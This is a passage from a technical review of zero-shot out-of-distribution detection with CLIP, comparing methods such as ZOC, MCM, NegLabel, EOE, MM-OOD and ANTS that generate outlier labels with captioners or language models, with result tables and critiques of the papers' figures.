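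The problem also appeared in real data. With ImageNet-10 as the ID set and iNaturalist as the outliers, the two groups' scores overlapped around 0.5, and the filter reduced the overlap. (ZOC may not have had this exact problem. Its algorithm takes the union of the ID names and the generated words, and a literal set union would keep only one copy of "bird".)

Even so, MCM beat the improved pipeline on every outlier dataset when Ming and colleagues compared the two with ImageNet-20 as the ID set. They conclude that such methods depend too heavily on caption quality, and that a captioner reliable enough for any image adds a lot of computation.

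The comparison is weaker evidence against ZOC than it looks. The new pipeline has a better captioner, but it takes only the nouns from one caption. Esmaeilpour and colleagues had rejected that approach because its labels lacked diversity, so the new pipeline may have lost important variety in its labels.

MCM also left almost no room for improvement. On ImageNet-20, its average FPR95 against the four usual sets of far outliers is 2.60%, with an AUROC of 99.32%. If the comparison used those sets, extra labels could worsen the results far more than they could improve them.

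The filter was probably too weak for this test as well. ImageNet-20 includes "brown bear", "timber wolf" and "bullet train", but a captioner is likely to write "bear", "wolf" or "train". None of these shorter labels is identical to an ID name, so all would stay on the list as outlier labels.

### Do captioners fail with 1,000 classes?

Later papers often dismiss ZOC as unable to scale to long lists of ID classes. The evidence for this claim is weaker than the number of papers repeating it suggests. Ming and colleagues made the claim about ImageNet in 2022, but their comparison used 20 ID classes and a different captioner.

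Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection*, call ZOC "inflexible and unreliable" when there are many ID classes. Their method, CLIPN, trains a second text encoder to recognize what an image does not show. They compare it with ZOC only on the small CIFAR tasks, using ZOC's published figures, and note that no trained ZOC model was publicly available. On CIFAR-10, ZOC has a higher AUROC than CLIPN (93.0% against 90.1%), although it started from a better CLIP baseline. On CIFAR-100, CLIPN is ahead by less than half a point.

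*Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements with 1,000 classes. Its method, NegLabel, selects 10,000 nouns and adjectives from WordNet that are far from the ID names in CLIP's text space, instead of generating labels. The control uses words drawn at random from WordNet. The table shows the results in percent, with ImageNet-1K as the ID set. The figures for random words are averages over ten draws.

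| Outliers | AUROC, MCM | AUROC, ZOC | AUROC, 100 random words | FPR95, MCM | FPR95, ZOC | FPR95, 100 random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 94.59 | 86.09 | 96.06 | 32.20 | 87.30 | 20.08 |
| SUN | 92.25 | 81.20 | 92.10 | 38.80 | 81.51 | 42.79 |
| Places | 90.31 | 83.39 | 88.06 | 46.20 | 73.06 | 55.40 |
| Texture | 86.12 | 76.46 | 84.84 | 58.50 | 98.90 | 61.73 |
| Average | 90.82 | 81.79 | 90.27 | 43.93 | 85.19 | 45.00 |

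On ImageNet-1K, ZOC's AUROC is 9 points lower than MCM's, although on the small tasks it beat CLIP's plain softmax by almost 4 points. ZOC also does clearly worse than 100 random words chosen without using the image or the ID list. NegLabel's full set of 10,000 selected words reaches an AUROC of 94.21% and an FPR95 of 25.40%, so outlier labels can work even with 1,000 ID classes.

This is a single set of results, and it depends on how well the rerun reproduced the original decoder. The outliers also changed with the number of classes, from the everyday objects and animals in CIFAR to plants, scenes and textures. The results therefore show that ZOC performed poorly on this benchmark, but not that the number of classes was the cause.

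### Which explanation fits

Jiang and colleagues suggest that with so many ID classes, the captioner may fail to generate effective labels. The limited vocabulary that Ming and colleagues pointed out could be one cause. It's plausibly a problem for textures, since people who caption photographs mostly describe objects and scenes. But ZOC doesn't need the exact name of an outlier, as the boat example showed, and words for rooms, streets and landscapes should be common in MS-COCO captions. If vocabulary were the main problem, ZOC should have done relatively well on SUN and Places. But its AUROC is 11 points below MCM's on SUN and 7 below on Places, compared with about 9 on iNaturalist and 10 on Texture.

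The losses are fairly similar across four very different kinds of outliers, which suggests that they come from the ID images, which all four tests share. Captions that describe ID classes would lower the scores of ID images in every test. ZOC's AUROC on iNaturalist is almost the same as MCM's on Texture (86.09% and 86.12%), but its FPR95 is far higher (87.30% compared with 58.50%). Like the heavy penalty on ImageNet-10, this suggests that a minority of ID images scored very low, as would happen if the captioner sometimes found a word that fit an ID image better than any ID name did.

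Such words should be more common with ImageNet-1K than with a handful of broad classes. If "dog" is a class name, a generated "dog" does no harm as long as the program removes duplicates. But ImageNet-1K lists more than a hundred individual breeds, so "dog" isn't removed as a duplicate, even though it correctly describes all of their images. CLIP may well match a husky to "dog" about as strongly as to "Siberian husky". Keeping 35 words per position makes it very likely that the generated labels include a word like this.

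This also explains how random words can do better than words chosen for the image. A random word rarely fits an ID image, whereas a captioner is meant to produce words that do. Both methods use the summed score, so its form probably doesn't explain the difference, although the temperatures may differ.

Overlap with the ID classes therefore seems the better explanation, though vocabulary may also contribute on textures. This is an inference from summary figures. A direct test would run the same captioner on ID class lists of different lengths, with and without the words that describe ID classes.

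### What it costs per image

The amount of computation ZOC requires is a practical reason to avoid it, though it can't explain a low AUROC. With fixed labels, the text encoder processes each label once, before testing. Each image then requires only one dot product per label. Jiang and colleagues report about 1 millisecond per image for 10,000 labels, after a few minutes spent selecting the labels.

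ZOC generates new labels for every image, so a direct implementation has to run the text encoder hundreds of times per image. Wang and colleagues report that CLIP ViT-B/32, which has the same patch size as ZOC's encoder, uses 141 billion operations in the image encoder and 95 billion in the text encoder for a batch of 16. That is about 8.8 billion per image and 5.9 billion per text. Encoding 200 distinct labels would therefore take about 135 times as much computation as encoding the image.

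A program could avoid most of this encoding by encoding all of BERT's roughly 30,000 vocabulary entries in advance and looking up the vectors when needed. This would take about as much computation as encoding 200 labels for each of 150 images, which is trivial for a system that processes thousands of images.

The remaining computation is in the decoder. A 24-layer model of this size has roughly 400 million weights and needs about two operations per weight for each word, so a ten-word description would take around 8 billion operations, about as many as encoding the image. The delay would be longer than expected from the operation count because the decoder has to produce the words one after another. ZOC would still be slower than a method with fixed labels, but by much less than in the direct implementation.

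### Work since 2025

Newer captioners and image taggers (models that list what is visible in a picture) might do much better than a decoder trained on MS-COCO. Some methods from 2025 take other approaches. *NegRefine* refines outlier labels like those NegLabel uses, and *ClusterMine* mines concepts from collections of text.

*SimLabel* (2025) describes a method that finds classes similar to each ID class, using a text hierarchy, a language model or the alignment between images and text. The method treats a match with these similar classes as evidence that an image is ID, on the assumption that ID images should match them consistently. In ZOC, a word similar to an ID class always counts as evidence that the image is OOD.

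None of the three tests a modern captioner or tagger as the source of outlier labels for each image. A more accurate captioner might not solve the problem, because it would also describe ID images more accurately. For an image from the ID class "Siberian husky", a simple filter could remove the label "Siberian husky" as a duplicate, but "dog" or "sled dog" would pass the filter and compete with the correct class.

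## Language models that propose labels from class names

EOE, the method of Cao and colleagues, uses a language model to generate one list of outlier labels from the ID class names and applies that list to every image. Because the language model isn't given the images, it is less likely than ZOC's captioner to produce a word that fits a particular ID image, but it has to predict what the outliers will be.

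The main experiments use GPT-3.5-turbo-16k, an OpenAI model from 2023, with its sampling randomness set to zero. Because the answers can still vary, Cao and colleagues request each list three times and average the results. A program deletes any proposed name that exactly matches an ID name.

### Three ways to ask

Cao and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for each kind of outlier:

| Prompt | What it asks for | Some of GPT-3.5's answers |
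|---|---|---|
| Far | Sort the ID classes into broad groups by appearance, then list things that look like those groups but are unrelated to them | For a list of dishes: orchid, watermelon, sunflower, neon graffiti |
| Near | For one ID class, name look-alikes that come from other domains | For "horse": zebra, giraffe, deer |
| Fine-grained | Name further members of the same category that are missing from the list | For 50 dishes: durian, affogato, pizza |

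The far and fine-grained prompts cover the whole ID list in one request. Cao and colleagues say the grouping step makes the far prompt practical for long lists. The near prompt needs one request per class, so ImageNet-1K would need 1,000 requests.

GPT-3.5 followed the near prompt only loosely. Zebras, giraffes and deer look like horses, but they are all hoofed mammals and hardly come from other domains. This probably helped, because a stricter answer would have left out "zebra", which is a true outlier name when ImageNet-10 is the ID set and ImageNet-20 supplies the outliers. The answer to the fine-grained prompt also included a true outlier name, "pizza", which is one of the dataset's dishes but not one of the 50 ID classes.

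Each prompt includes a worked example to show the answer format. The far prompt's example lists a husky, a Garfield cat, churches and a truck, and the answer given is black stone, mountain, ginkgo tree, river and rapeseed. The fine-grained prompt's example lists ten dog breeds, and the answer is ten more breeds.

Cao and colleagues write that these examples contain no ID classes, which isn't quite right. Rapeseed is a class in ImageNet-1K, and the dog breeds include beagle, boxer and Saint Bernard, which are all in the Oxford pet dataset. In the fine-grained pet test, each of these three breeds is either an ID class or one of the actual outlier classes. The effect is probably small because the list has 500 labels.

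### The labels for ImageNet-1K

Cao and colleagues printed the labels a language model returned when asked for 300 outlier labels for ImageNet-1K. Almost all describe landscapes, weather, night skies or flowers, such as "Misty waterfall", "Thunderstorm clouds" and "Blooming poppy field". The few exceptions include "Fireworks", "Water droplet" and "Urban cityscape view". The only vehicles are hot air balloons, and there are no tools or dishes. Animals appear only as part of a scene, as in "Desert oasis with camels", "Safari wildlife" and "Vibrant butterfly garden".

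The list also repeats labels, so only 172 of its 296 are distinct. The second half consists of the same block of 49 labels, from "Lavender field" to "Desert oasis with camels", three times in a row.

Two things could explain the scenery labels. ImageNet-1K covers so many animals, foods, vehicles and household objects that scenery may be one of the few subjects unrelated to its broad groups. GPT-3.5 may also have imitated the prompt's worked example, whose answers are all natural things and include a mountain and a river. Running the prompt with a different example would separate these explanations, but Cao and colleagues don't report doing this.

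Either way, the list happens to suit the usual benchmark. SUN and Places consist of scenes, and the iNaturalist subset consists of plants. Texture is the exception, since none of the printed labels names a surface or a pattern. FPR95 (in percent, with β = 0.25) follows the same division:

| Outliers | MCM | 100 labels | 300 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 30.92 | 20.40 | 20.19 | 12.29 |
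| SUN | 37.59 | 22.65 | 22.64 | 20.40 |
| Places | 44.71 | 31.82 | 31.77 | 30.16 |
| Texture | 57.85 | 58.54 | 57.19 | 57.53 |

GPT-3.5 didn't know what the test outliers were, so this is a fair result for EOE. But the gains on SUN and Places are a poor guide to how EOE would handle unfamiliar objects.

### How many labels to request

Requesting 300 labels instead of 100 changes almost nothing in this table, partly because the 300 requested labels produced only 172 distinct ones. Going from 300 to 500 helps mainly on iNaturalist, perhaps because the longer answers named more plants. FPR95 drops by about 8 points there, compared with about 2 on SUN and Places.

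Cao and colleagues requested a separate list for each length, so a longer list doesn't necessarily contain the shorter one. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of having more labels with the effect of having different labels. Results on the fine-grained food test suggest that the effect of different labels can be large. FPR95 is 38.36% with 100 labels, 42.63% with 300 and 37.95% with 500, which is hard to explain by length alone.

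For most far and fine-grained tests, 100 labels seem to be enough. Across the four fine-grained tests, 100 labels lower average FPR95 from MCM's 68.72% to 62.23%, and 500 labels lower it only to 60.52%. With all 200 bird species as the ID set and the four far sets as outliers, FPR95 is 0.12% for every number of labels tested.

### Changing the language model

If the quality of the guessed labels limits EOE, a more capable language model should help. Cao and colleagues compared five models on three hard tests. The table gives FPR95 in percent, except in the last column.

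| Source of labels | Texture | NINCO | Food | Average | NINCO, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (MCM) | 57.85 | 79.40 | 43.38 | 60.21 | 74.27 |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.55 | 73.63 | 37.95 | 56.37 | 76.93 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 54.40 | 73.80 | 37.08 | 55.09 | 75.99 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 56.95 | 73.70 | 33.48 | 54.71 | 75.50 |
| Gemini Pro | 56.56 | 72.88 | 33.73 | 54.39 | 75.67 |
| GPT-4 | 53.65 | 73.41 | 35.66 | 54.24 | 74.96 |

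All five language models beat MCM on average. GPT-3.5 has the highest (worst) average FPR95 of the five, so the main results don't depend on a lucky choice of model.

The choice of language model hardly matters on NINCO. All five models have FPR95 values within a point of each other, with GPT-4 at 73.41% and GPT-3.5 at 73.63%. GPT-4 has the worst AUROC of the five, and GPT-3.5 has the best. More general knowledge doesn't seem to produce better labels for this test, so the limiting factor may be the prompt or CLIP itself. On Texture, however, GPT-4 is about 4 points better than GPT-3.5.

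These models all date from 2023 or early 2024, so a current one might give a larger gain. Of two older models, Claude 2 failed to process a list as long as ImageNet-1K, which Cao and colleagues attribute to safety precautions, and Llama 2 7B didn't follow the required output format. Both had a lower FPR95 than GPT-3.5 on the much smaller ImageNet-10 test.

A language model can suggest sensible look-alikes only for classes it has learned about. For specialist or entirely new classes, Cao and colleagues suggest asking the model whether it understands the names and falling back to MCM if it doesn't. The user could also describe the classes' appearance in the prompt. They test neither idea, and the first relies on the model correctly reporting when it doesn't understand a name.

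### Choosing a prompt without knowing the outliers

There is an awkward assumption behind the three prompts. Choosing one means knowing whether the outliers will be far, near or fine-grained, whereas a classifier in use could meet all three kinds on the same day. Cao and colleagues call this a minor limitation. To check it, they used the far prompt on the near and fine-grained tests as well (FPR95 in percent):

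| ID set | MCM | Matching prompt | Far prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | 5.00 | 4.20 | 5.47 |
| ImageNet-20 | 17.40 | 13.93 | 11.40 |
| Birds | 83.58 | 74.74 | 77.84 |
| Cars | 83.99 | 76.83 | 76.24 |
| Food | 43.38 | 37.95 | 39.98 |
| Pets | 63.92 | 52.55 | 67.27 |

The far prompt keeps about half of the average improvement over MCM across the six tests. Most of the loss comes from the pets test, where the far prompt gives 67.27%, which is worse than using no outlier labels. Without the pets test, it keeps almost 90% of the improvement.

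The far prompt's AUROC on pets is still better than MCM's (88.21% against 84.88%), so the cause may be a single ID breed that matches an outlier label too well. This test has only 18 ID breeds, so one breed can make up more than 5% of the ID images.

On ImageNet-20, the far prompt does better than the matching near prompt, at 11.40% against 13.93%. With the near prompt, the language model proposes look-alikes for every ID class, and some of these may fit ID images as well as the real names do. Cao and colleagues had to filter out names that were too similar to the ID names for this dataset. The far prompt probably produces more distant labels, which would be less likely to fit ID images.

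So the choice of prompt matters, but a wrong guess usually loses only part of the gain. The reverse mistake, listing only unfamiliar birds and then encountering photographs of kitchens, could be worse, but Cao and colleagues don't test the fine-grained prompt on far outliers. They also don't try combining labels from all three prompts. That would remove the need to choose, though each added label could also match an ID image.

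### Training on generated text

Generated text can also serve as training data. EOE's name alludes to outlier exposure, a method from Hendrycks and colleagues that trains a classifier on its ID classes while penalizing confident predictions on images from other datasets. *On the Powerfulness of Textual Outlier Exposure for Visual OoD Detection* (Park, Mok and colleagues, 2023) replaces the outlier images with text.

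The method leaves CLIP unchanged and trains a linear classifier on the output of its image encoder. The classifier is trained to predict the correct class for ID images and to give every class the same probability for outlier text. It can take text vectors as input because CLIP's text and image vectors have the same form. The two kinds still occupy somewhat different regions, so the method adds random noise to the text vectors to reduce the gap. The method isn't zero-shot, since it needs labelled images of the ID classes, and it uses the text only during training.

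A first experiment used existing class names as the outlier text, with ImageNet-20 as the ID set and ImageNet-10 as the outliers. Training on images from four other datasets gave an average FPR95 of 24.55%, while training on those datasets' class names gave 16.10% and more consistent results. Between 47 and 110 names replaced 5,640 to 10,000 images, though the team trained for 300 epochs with names and only 25 with images.

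Park and colleagues then generated three kinds of outlier text:

- For words, they ran a ZOC-style decoder on ID images and ranked its words by similarity to those images. They skipped roughly the first 30, which might describe the ID class too well, and kept the next 25 after removing class names.
- For descriptions, they asked GPT-3 what each ID class looks like and removed the class name from the answer.
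- For captions, they ran the captioner BLIP-2 on ID images and kept 15% of the results, with the aim of discarding captions too close to the ID classes.

Park and colleagues found that CLIP matches a description of a Siamese cat (light fur with dark points on the face, ears, legs and tail) to pictures that clearly aren't Siamese cats, which is why the description can serve as an outlier. As an extra label in a zero-shot detector, it could still take probability from the correct class. Here the classifier also learns from real pictures of the class, which should limit that effect.

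The table shows their FPR95 in percent, with MCM's values from Cao and colleagues for comparison. The bird splits may differ between the two papers.

| Training text | ImageNet-1K, four far sets | ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-20 | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 59.57 | 4.60 | 9.00 | 80.34 |
| Descriptions | 61.58 | 3.60 | 7.20 | 82.56 |
| Captions | 58.21 | 5.30 | 8.60 | 85.92 |
| None needed (MCM) | 42.77 | 5.00 | 17.40 | 83.58 |

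Descriptions work well on ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20. With 1,000 ID classes, however, all three kinds of text do much worse than MCM, which uses the same version of CLIP and needs no training. Outlier text does improve the trained classifier, but without it the classifier's FPR95 is 93.87%, much worse than MCM's.

The paper's improvement over training on outlier images also seems to come mostly from using CLIP, with a smaller part from replacing images with text. On ImageNet-20, the paper reports 89.80% for ordinary outlier exposure and 7.20% for descriptions, a difference of 82.6 points. The first experiment had already reached 24.55% on this test by training on outlier images with CLIP.

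*Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Peer-Class Generated by Large Language Model* (2024) uses names that are more like EOE's. Its method, ODPC, prompts GPT-3 for categories that resemble each ID class in meaning or appearance, and keeps three "peer classes" per ID class that aren't ID classes themselves. It then trains a few extra layers on top of CLIP to pull each ID image towards its own class name and away from other text. The training also pushes ID images away from artificial outliers, which are made by blending two images or by blending a class name's vector with a peer's. At test time, ODPC measures how far an image is from its nearest training images, without using the names.

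On the five small tasks that Esmaeilpour and colleagues used for ZOC, ODPC has an average AUROC of 92.1%, compared with ZOC's 91.0%. ODPC scores higher on four of the tasks but lower on CIFAR-100 (80.2% against 82.1%), although the ODPC paper claims that it outperforms all baselines.

The contribution of the peer classes is unclear. On TinyImageNet, AUROC is 79.5% with plain CLIP features, 80.5% with ODPC without blending, and 88.8% with the full method, so blending seems to provide most of the gain. However, removing blending also removes one of the ways ODPC uses the peer names, and the paper doesn't test blending without peer classes.

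Park and colleagues' group later stopped using images in training. *Textual Training for the Hassle-Free Removal of Unwanted Visual Data* (Lee, Mok and colleagues, 2024) trains detectors of unwanted images using only text and an existing vision-language model, with hateful images as a second application.

### Asking for something other than outlier names

A language model can also describe the known classes instead of guessing the unknown ones. Dai, Lang and colleagues found in *Exploring Large Language Models for Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection* that indiscriminate use of these descriptions severely harms detection, because the language model makes up some of the details. This fits with Park and colleagues' observation that CLIP may not match a description of a class to the right images. It also suggests that the descriptions need checking before a detector treats them as evidence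 that an image is ID.

Lee, Chen and Wu (2025) observe in *Harnessing Large Language and Vision-Language Models for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* that earlier work concentrated on far outliers, possibly at the expense of near ones. They ask a language model for broader classes that contain the ID classes, and for descriptions of typical backgrounds. They encode both with CLIP and subtract the background features from those of the broader classes, which should leave a cleaner representation of the objects. They then use this representation to choose outlier labels from WordNet. The labels are therefore all dictionary words, but a poor description from the language model could still lead to a poor selection.

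## Multimodal models that look at images before proposing labels

Kim, Lee and Hwang (2024) report in *Reflexive Guidance* that GPT-4o labelled a close-up of a scaly surface "goldfish" when it had to sort pictures into 200 known classes. When they asked it to look at the same picture and name similar things, its answers included fish scales, chainmail, crocodile skin and mosaic. A language model given only the class name "goldfish" would probably suggest other fish rather than chainmail, though a photograph of chainmail could cause the same mistake.

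GPT-4o is a multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text. ZOC's captioner also takes images as input, but it can only describe them. A multimodal model follows instructions, so a user can ask it for look-alikes or for a description that leaves out the ID name.

The methods differ most in where they get their images. MM-OOD uses labelled images of the ID classes when near outliers are expected. ANTS uses earlier test images and needs some of them to be outliers. Reflexive Guidance uses the image it is about to classify.

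### MM-OOD: pictures of the known classes

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), who present MM-OOD in *Vision Also You Need*, keep EOE's score and change only how they obtain the labels. For near outliers, the method works as follows:

1. CLIP encodes all the available images of an ID class, and the program averages their vectors.
2. The image closest to this average becomes the representative of the class.
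3. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open multimodal model, receives this image and the class name. Like EOE's near prompt, the request is for look-alikes from other domains.
4. The answers for all the ID classes together form the list of outlier labels.

The prompt includes worked examples, such as gray wolf, black stone and red panda for a husky, and balloons, blowfish and hat for a basketball.

This part of MM-OOD needs labelled images of every ID class, so it isn't zero-shot in the sense of using class names alone, although the paper calls it that.

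For far outliers, showing LLaVA an ID image backfired because its suggestions stayed too close to that image. Xu and colleagues therefore show it a picture of an outlier, which they have to generate first. GPT-4 sorts the ID classes into broad groups, and three steps follow:

1. **Sketch.** LLaVA proposes outlier labels from text alone, and the method picks the one least like the broad group.
2. **Generate.** Stable Diffusion v1.5, an image generator, draws a picture of that label.
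3. **Elaborate.** LLaVA looks at the picture and proposes the final outlier labels.

The sequence, which the paper calls a multi-round conversation, runs only once. It doesn't test the final labels with CLIP and revise the poor ones. The far version also uses a generated picture instead of a real photograph. This picture can steer LLaVA away from the ID classes, but it can't show which real images CLIP confuses with them.

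The score then uses the final labels with EOE's settings, a temperature of 1 and β = 0.25. For users who don't know which kind of outlier to expect, Xu and colleagues suggest taking half the labels from each version, but they give no results for this mixture.

### How much MM-OOD gains over EOE

The pictures seem to help with near outliers (FPR95 in percent):

| Outlier labels | ImageNet-10 as ID set | ImageNet-20 as ID set |
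|---|---|---|
| None (MCM) | 5.72 | 9.05 |
| EOE | 7.01 | 6.37 |
| MM-OOD | 3.84 | 5.18 |
| True outlier names | 0.20 | 0.20 |

MM-OOD has the lowest error of the three usable methods on both tests, but its improvement is less than half of that from the true names. These figures aren't comparable with those of Cao and colleagues, who report 17.40% for MCM on ImageNet-20. MCM uses no generated labels, so the difference must come from another part of the setup. Their figure for EOE on ImageNet-10, 4.20%, is much closer to MM-OOD's result than the 7.01% in this table is.

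There is little room for improvement on far outliers. The next table shows the average FPR95 over the four usual far-outlier datasets. EOE and MM-OOD both use outlier labels generated by LLaVA, with 12 per ID class. MaxLogit uses the highest similarity to an ID class name, without a softmax or outlier labels.

| ID set | MCM | MaxLogit | EOE | MM-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 13.91 | 3.86 | 3.82 | 3.94 |
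| Cars | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Food | 2.95 | 1.93 | 2.22 | 1.12 |
| Pets | 6.01 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Average | 5.84 | 1.59 | 1.65 | 1.43 |

MM-OOD beats EOE by 0.22 points on average, which means it accepts about 22 fewer outliers in every 10,000. This lead comes entirely from the food dataset, since MM-OOD ties with EOE on cars and does slightly worse on birds and pets. MaxLogit, which doesn't need a language model, beats EOE on average and beats both methods on pets.

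Even the lead on food depends on the number of broad groups. Xu and colleagues varied this number and also tried Qwen2-VL, another open multimodal model (average FPR95 in percent):

| Model | Broad groups | EOE | MM-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 10 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 20 | 2.22 | 1.12 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 40 | 1.22 | 1.07 |
| Qwen2-VL | 10 | 3.78 | 2.60 |
| Qwen2-VL | 20 | 4.22 | 3.65 |
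| Qwen2-VL | 40 | 2.66 | 2.47 |

(The four results behind the first EOE figure actually average 1.51%, so the paper contains a misprint somewhere.)

The main comparison uses the food result for 20 groups, where EOE with LLaVA happens to do worst. With the food results for 10 or 40 groups instead, both methods would average about 1.4% across the four ID sets. MM-OOD still beats EOE in every row, so the generated picture may well help a little. But with Qwen2-VL, MM-OOD at 20 groups is worse than MCM's 2.95%, and EOE is worse than MCM at both 10 and 20.

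MM-OOD takes only slightly longer to run than EOE. With food as the ID set and six outlier labels per class, Xu and colleagues report a run time of 124 minutes 37 seconds on one A100 GPU, compared with 120 minutes 28 seconds for EOE.

The results on ImageNet-1K are more worrying. MM-OOD's best average FPR95 is 57.34%, against 58.27% for EOE with the same model. The paper presents this as evidence that MM-OOD scales, but its ImageNet-1K table omits MCM, which gets about 43% on these test sets with the same version of CLIP. EOE with GPT-3.5 gets about 30%. The labels from LLaVA therefore seem to hurt detection here, with or without the generated picture.

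### ANTS: descriptions of earlier test images

*ANTS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes its images from the test stream, so it needs no labelled ID images. It first scores each test image with NegLabel, the method that uses 10,000 dictionary words. Among the images that score below 0.9, it stores the lower-scoring half as likely outliers.

LLaVA-1.5-7B then describes each stored image. The prompt asks for fewer than eight words and forbids the ID name that CLIP predicted for that image. One description is "A boat on water under a cloudy sky." ANTS uses these descriptions as outlier labels for the images it scores.

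The sentences can describe the setting as well as the object. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, an average length of 8.4 words worked best, so LLaVA often exceeded the word limit. Much longer descriptions did worse, and so did those under three words.

But a sentence such as "a grey animal standing in snow" doesn't distinguish a wolf from a husky, so ANTS builds a second list for near outliers. It counts how many test images CLIP has assigned to each ID class and selects the 8% of classes with the highest counts (80 classes for ImageNet-1K). LLaVA receives a test image and its predicted class name, and generates five names that resemble both. For one image, its output was donut, pastry, muffin, bread and croissant.

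The idea is that outliers raise the counts of the classes they resemble. If the stream contains many wolves, CLIP will probably assign a lot of them to "husky". But the formula counts ID images too. This does little harm on ImageNet, whose standard test set has the same number of images for every class. With a wildlife camera that mostly photographs deer, the method would select "deer" even if no outlier looked like a deer.

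### Weighing the two lists

ANTS calculates a separate ID score for each list. Both are summed scores at a temperature of 0.01. The final score is a weighted average:

S = λ × S(sentences) + (1 − λ) × S(look-alikes)

To set λ, ANTS averages each score over the stored images. If a is the average score with the sentences and b is the average with the look-alike names, then

λ = (1 − a) / ((1 − a) + (1 − b))

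Suppose the stored images' scores average 0.2 with the sentences and 0.6 with the look-alikes. The lower average means the images match the sentences more strongly, so the sentences get the larger weight, 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.67. If the averages were 0.7 and 0.4, the sentences' weight would be 0.33.

λ usually gives weight to both lists. It gets close to 1 or 0 only if one of the lists leaves the stored images with scores near 1, although the paper describes it as approaching 1 for far outliers and 0 for near ones. All images scored at one time share the same λ, so a stream that mixes kitchens with wolves gets an intermediate value.

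### What ANTS achieves on ImageNet-1K

The table gives FPR95 in percent, with ImageNet-1K as the ID set. The first column of results covers the usual four far sets. The other two columns come from OpenOOD, a benchmark collection whose near outliers are SSB-hard and NINCO and whose far outliers are iNaturalist, Texture and OpenImage-O, a varied set of photographs.

| Method | Usual far sets | OpenOOD, far | OpenOOD, near |
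|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 43.93 | 68.54 | 79.02 |
| EOE | 30.09 | 46.73 | 82.93 |
| NegLabel | 25.40 | 27.34 | 68.18 |
| AdaNeg | 18.92 | 17.31 | 67.51 |
| ANTS | 11.20 | 15.38 | 60.98 |

The fairest comparison for ANTS is with AdaNeg, which also learns from earlier test images but stores their CLIP features instead of having a model describe them. MCM, EOE and NegLabel score each image without using any others. On far outliers, AdaNeg closes much of the gap between NegLabel and ANTS, so a good part of ANTS's gain over NegLabel probably comes from using earlier test images. On near outliers, AdaNeg barely improves on NegLabel, while ANTS is about 7 points better but still accepts 61% of them.

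Zhu and colleagues also tested the components separately on OpenOOD (FPR95 in percent):

| Outlier labels | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| NegLabel's words | 68.18 | 27.34 |
| Sentences, without selecting likely outliers | 74.48 | 43.87 |
| Sentences, with selection | 73.70 | 19.22 |
| Look-alikes for all ID classes | 74.36 | 53.82 |
| Look-alikes for the selected classes | 63.11 | 23.44 |
| Both lists, equal weights | 62.05 | 21.65 |
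| Both lists, adaptive λ | 60.98 | 15.38 |

Choosing what to show the model matters at least as much as using one. When ANTS prompts the model for look-alikes of all 1,000 classes, it does worse than NegLabel on both tests. Prompting only for look-alikes of the selected classes cuts the error on far outliers by 30 points, presumably because most of the other look-alikes resembled ID images but not any outliers. The sentences help only with far outliers, and they make ANTS worse than NegLabel at detecting near ones.

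ANTS takes an average of 2.84 milliseconds per image, compared with 2.61 for NegLabel, although one description takes about 73 milliseconds. These averages imply only about one description for every 400 test images. That is hard to reconcile with a list of 10,000 sentences, unless most of the list still consists of the NegLabel words that ANTS starts with.

### When a stored image is really an ID image

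Suppose "Siberian husky" is an ID class and NegLabel gives a low score to an unusual photo of a husky. ANTS stores the photo as a likely outlier. It then prompts LLaVA to describe the photo without the words "Siberian husky", so LLaVA writes "a grey dog standing in deep snow", which becomes an outlier label.

The next husky photographed in snow might have a similarity of 0.29 to "Siberian husky" and 0.30 to that sentence. If all other labels match much worse, adding the sentences as labels lowers its score from nearly 1 to 0.27. A husky on a sofa might match the sentence at only 0.24 and would keep a score above 0.99. The sentence therefore harms only ID images that resemble the stored one. These images are likely to be unusual and to have low scores already, so the harm would show mainly in FPR95.

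Storing one husky by mistake doesn't cause ANTS to store others, because it always uses NegLabel's original score to decide what to store. The new sentence can still lower the final score of other huskies, and ANTS can't detect that NegLabel was wrong about the first one.

How often this happens depends on how common outliers are. Suppose there are 10,000 test images, and 10% of ID images and 90% of outliers score below 0.9. If 1,000 of the images are outliers, 900 ID images and 900 outliers score below 0.9. ANTS stores the lower-scoring half of these, which could consist entirely of outliers. If only 100 are outliers, 990 ID images and 90 outliers score below 0.9, and ANTS stores 540 images, at least 450 of which are ID images. If the stream contains no outliers, ANTS stores only ID images.

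The ablation shows that poor selection can hurt detection. Using the sentences without the selection step raises the far error to 43.87%, well above the 27.34% that NegLabel achieves with no descriptions. Zhu and colleagues report that ANTS still beats the previous best method when the weaker MCM makes the first selection, and that it copes with near outliers arriving before far ones or the reverse. Neither test shows what happens when outliers are rare.

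The same problem arises in *TTL* (Ye, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which doesn't use a multimodal model. TTL learns outlier prompts, which are adjustable text inputs for CLIP, from test images that MCM marks as likely outliers. Some of these images are actually ID, so TTL splits the marked images into confident and doubtful ones and pushes the prompts away from the doubtful ones. On the usual far sets, this step lowers FPR95 from 18.40% to 12.46%.

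A method that learns from its test images, such as TTL, can amplify whatever its first detector gets right or wrong. With a poor first detector, TTL raises FPR95 on OpenOOD's near outliers with ImageNet-1K from MCM's 84.17% to 89.44% and lowers AUROC from 69.22% to 56.3%. With a stronger first detector trained on ID images, it lowers FPR95 from 69.21% to 56.53%.

*Sparse MLLM Anchors, Dense Adaptation* (2026) uses descriptions of a few selected test images to guide the ongoing adaptation of a classifier, rather than adding them to the list of labels that compete with the ID names.

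### Reflexive Guidance: competition inside a prompt

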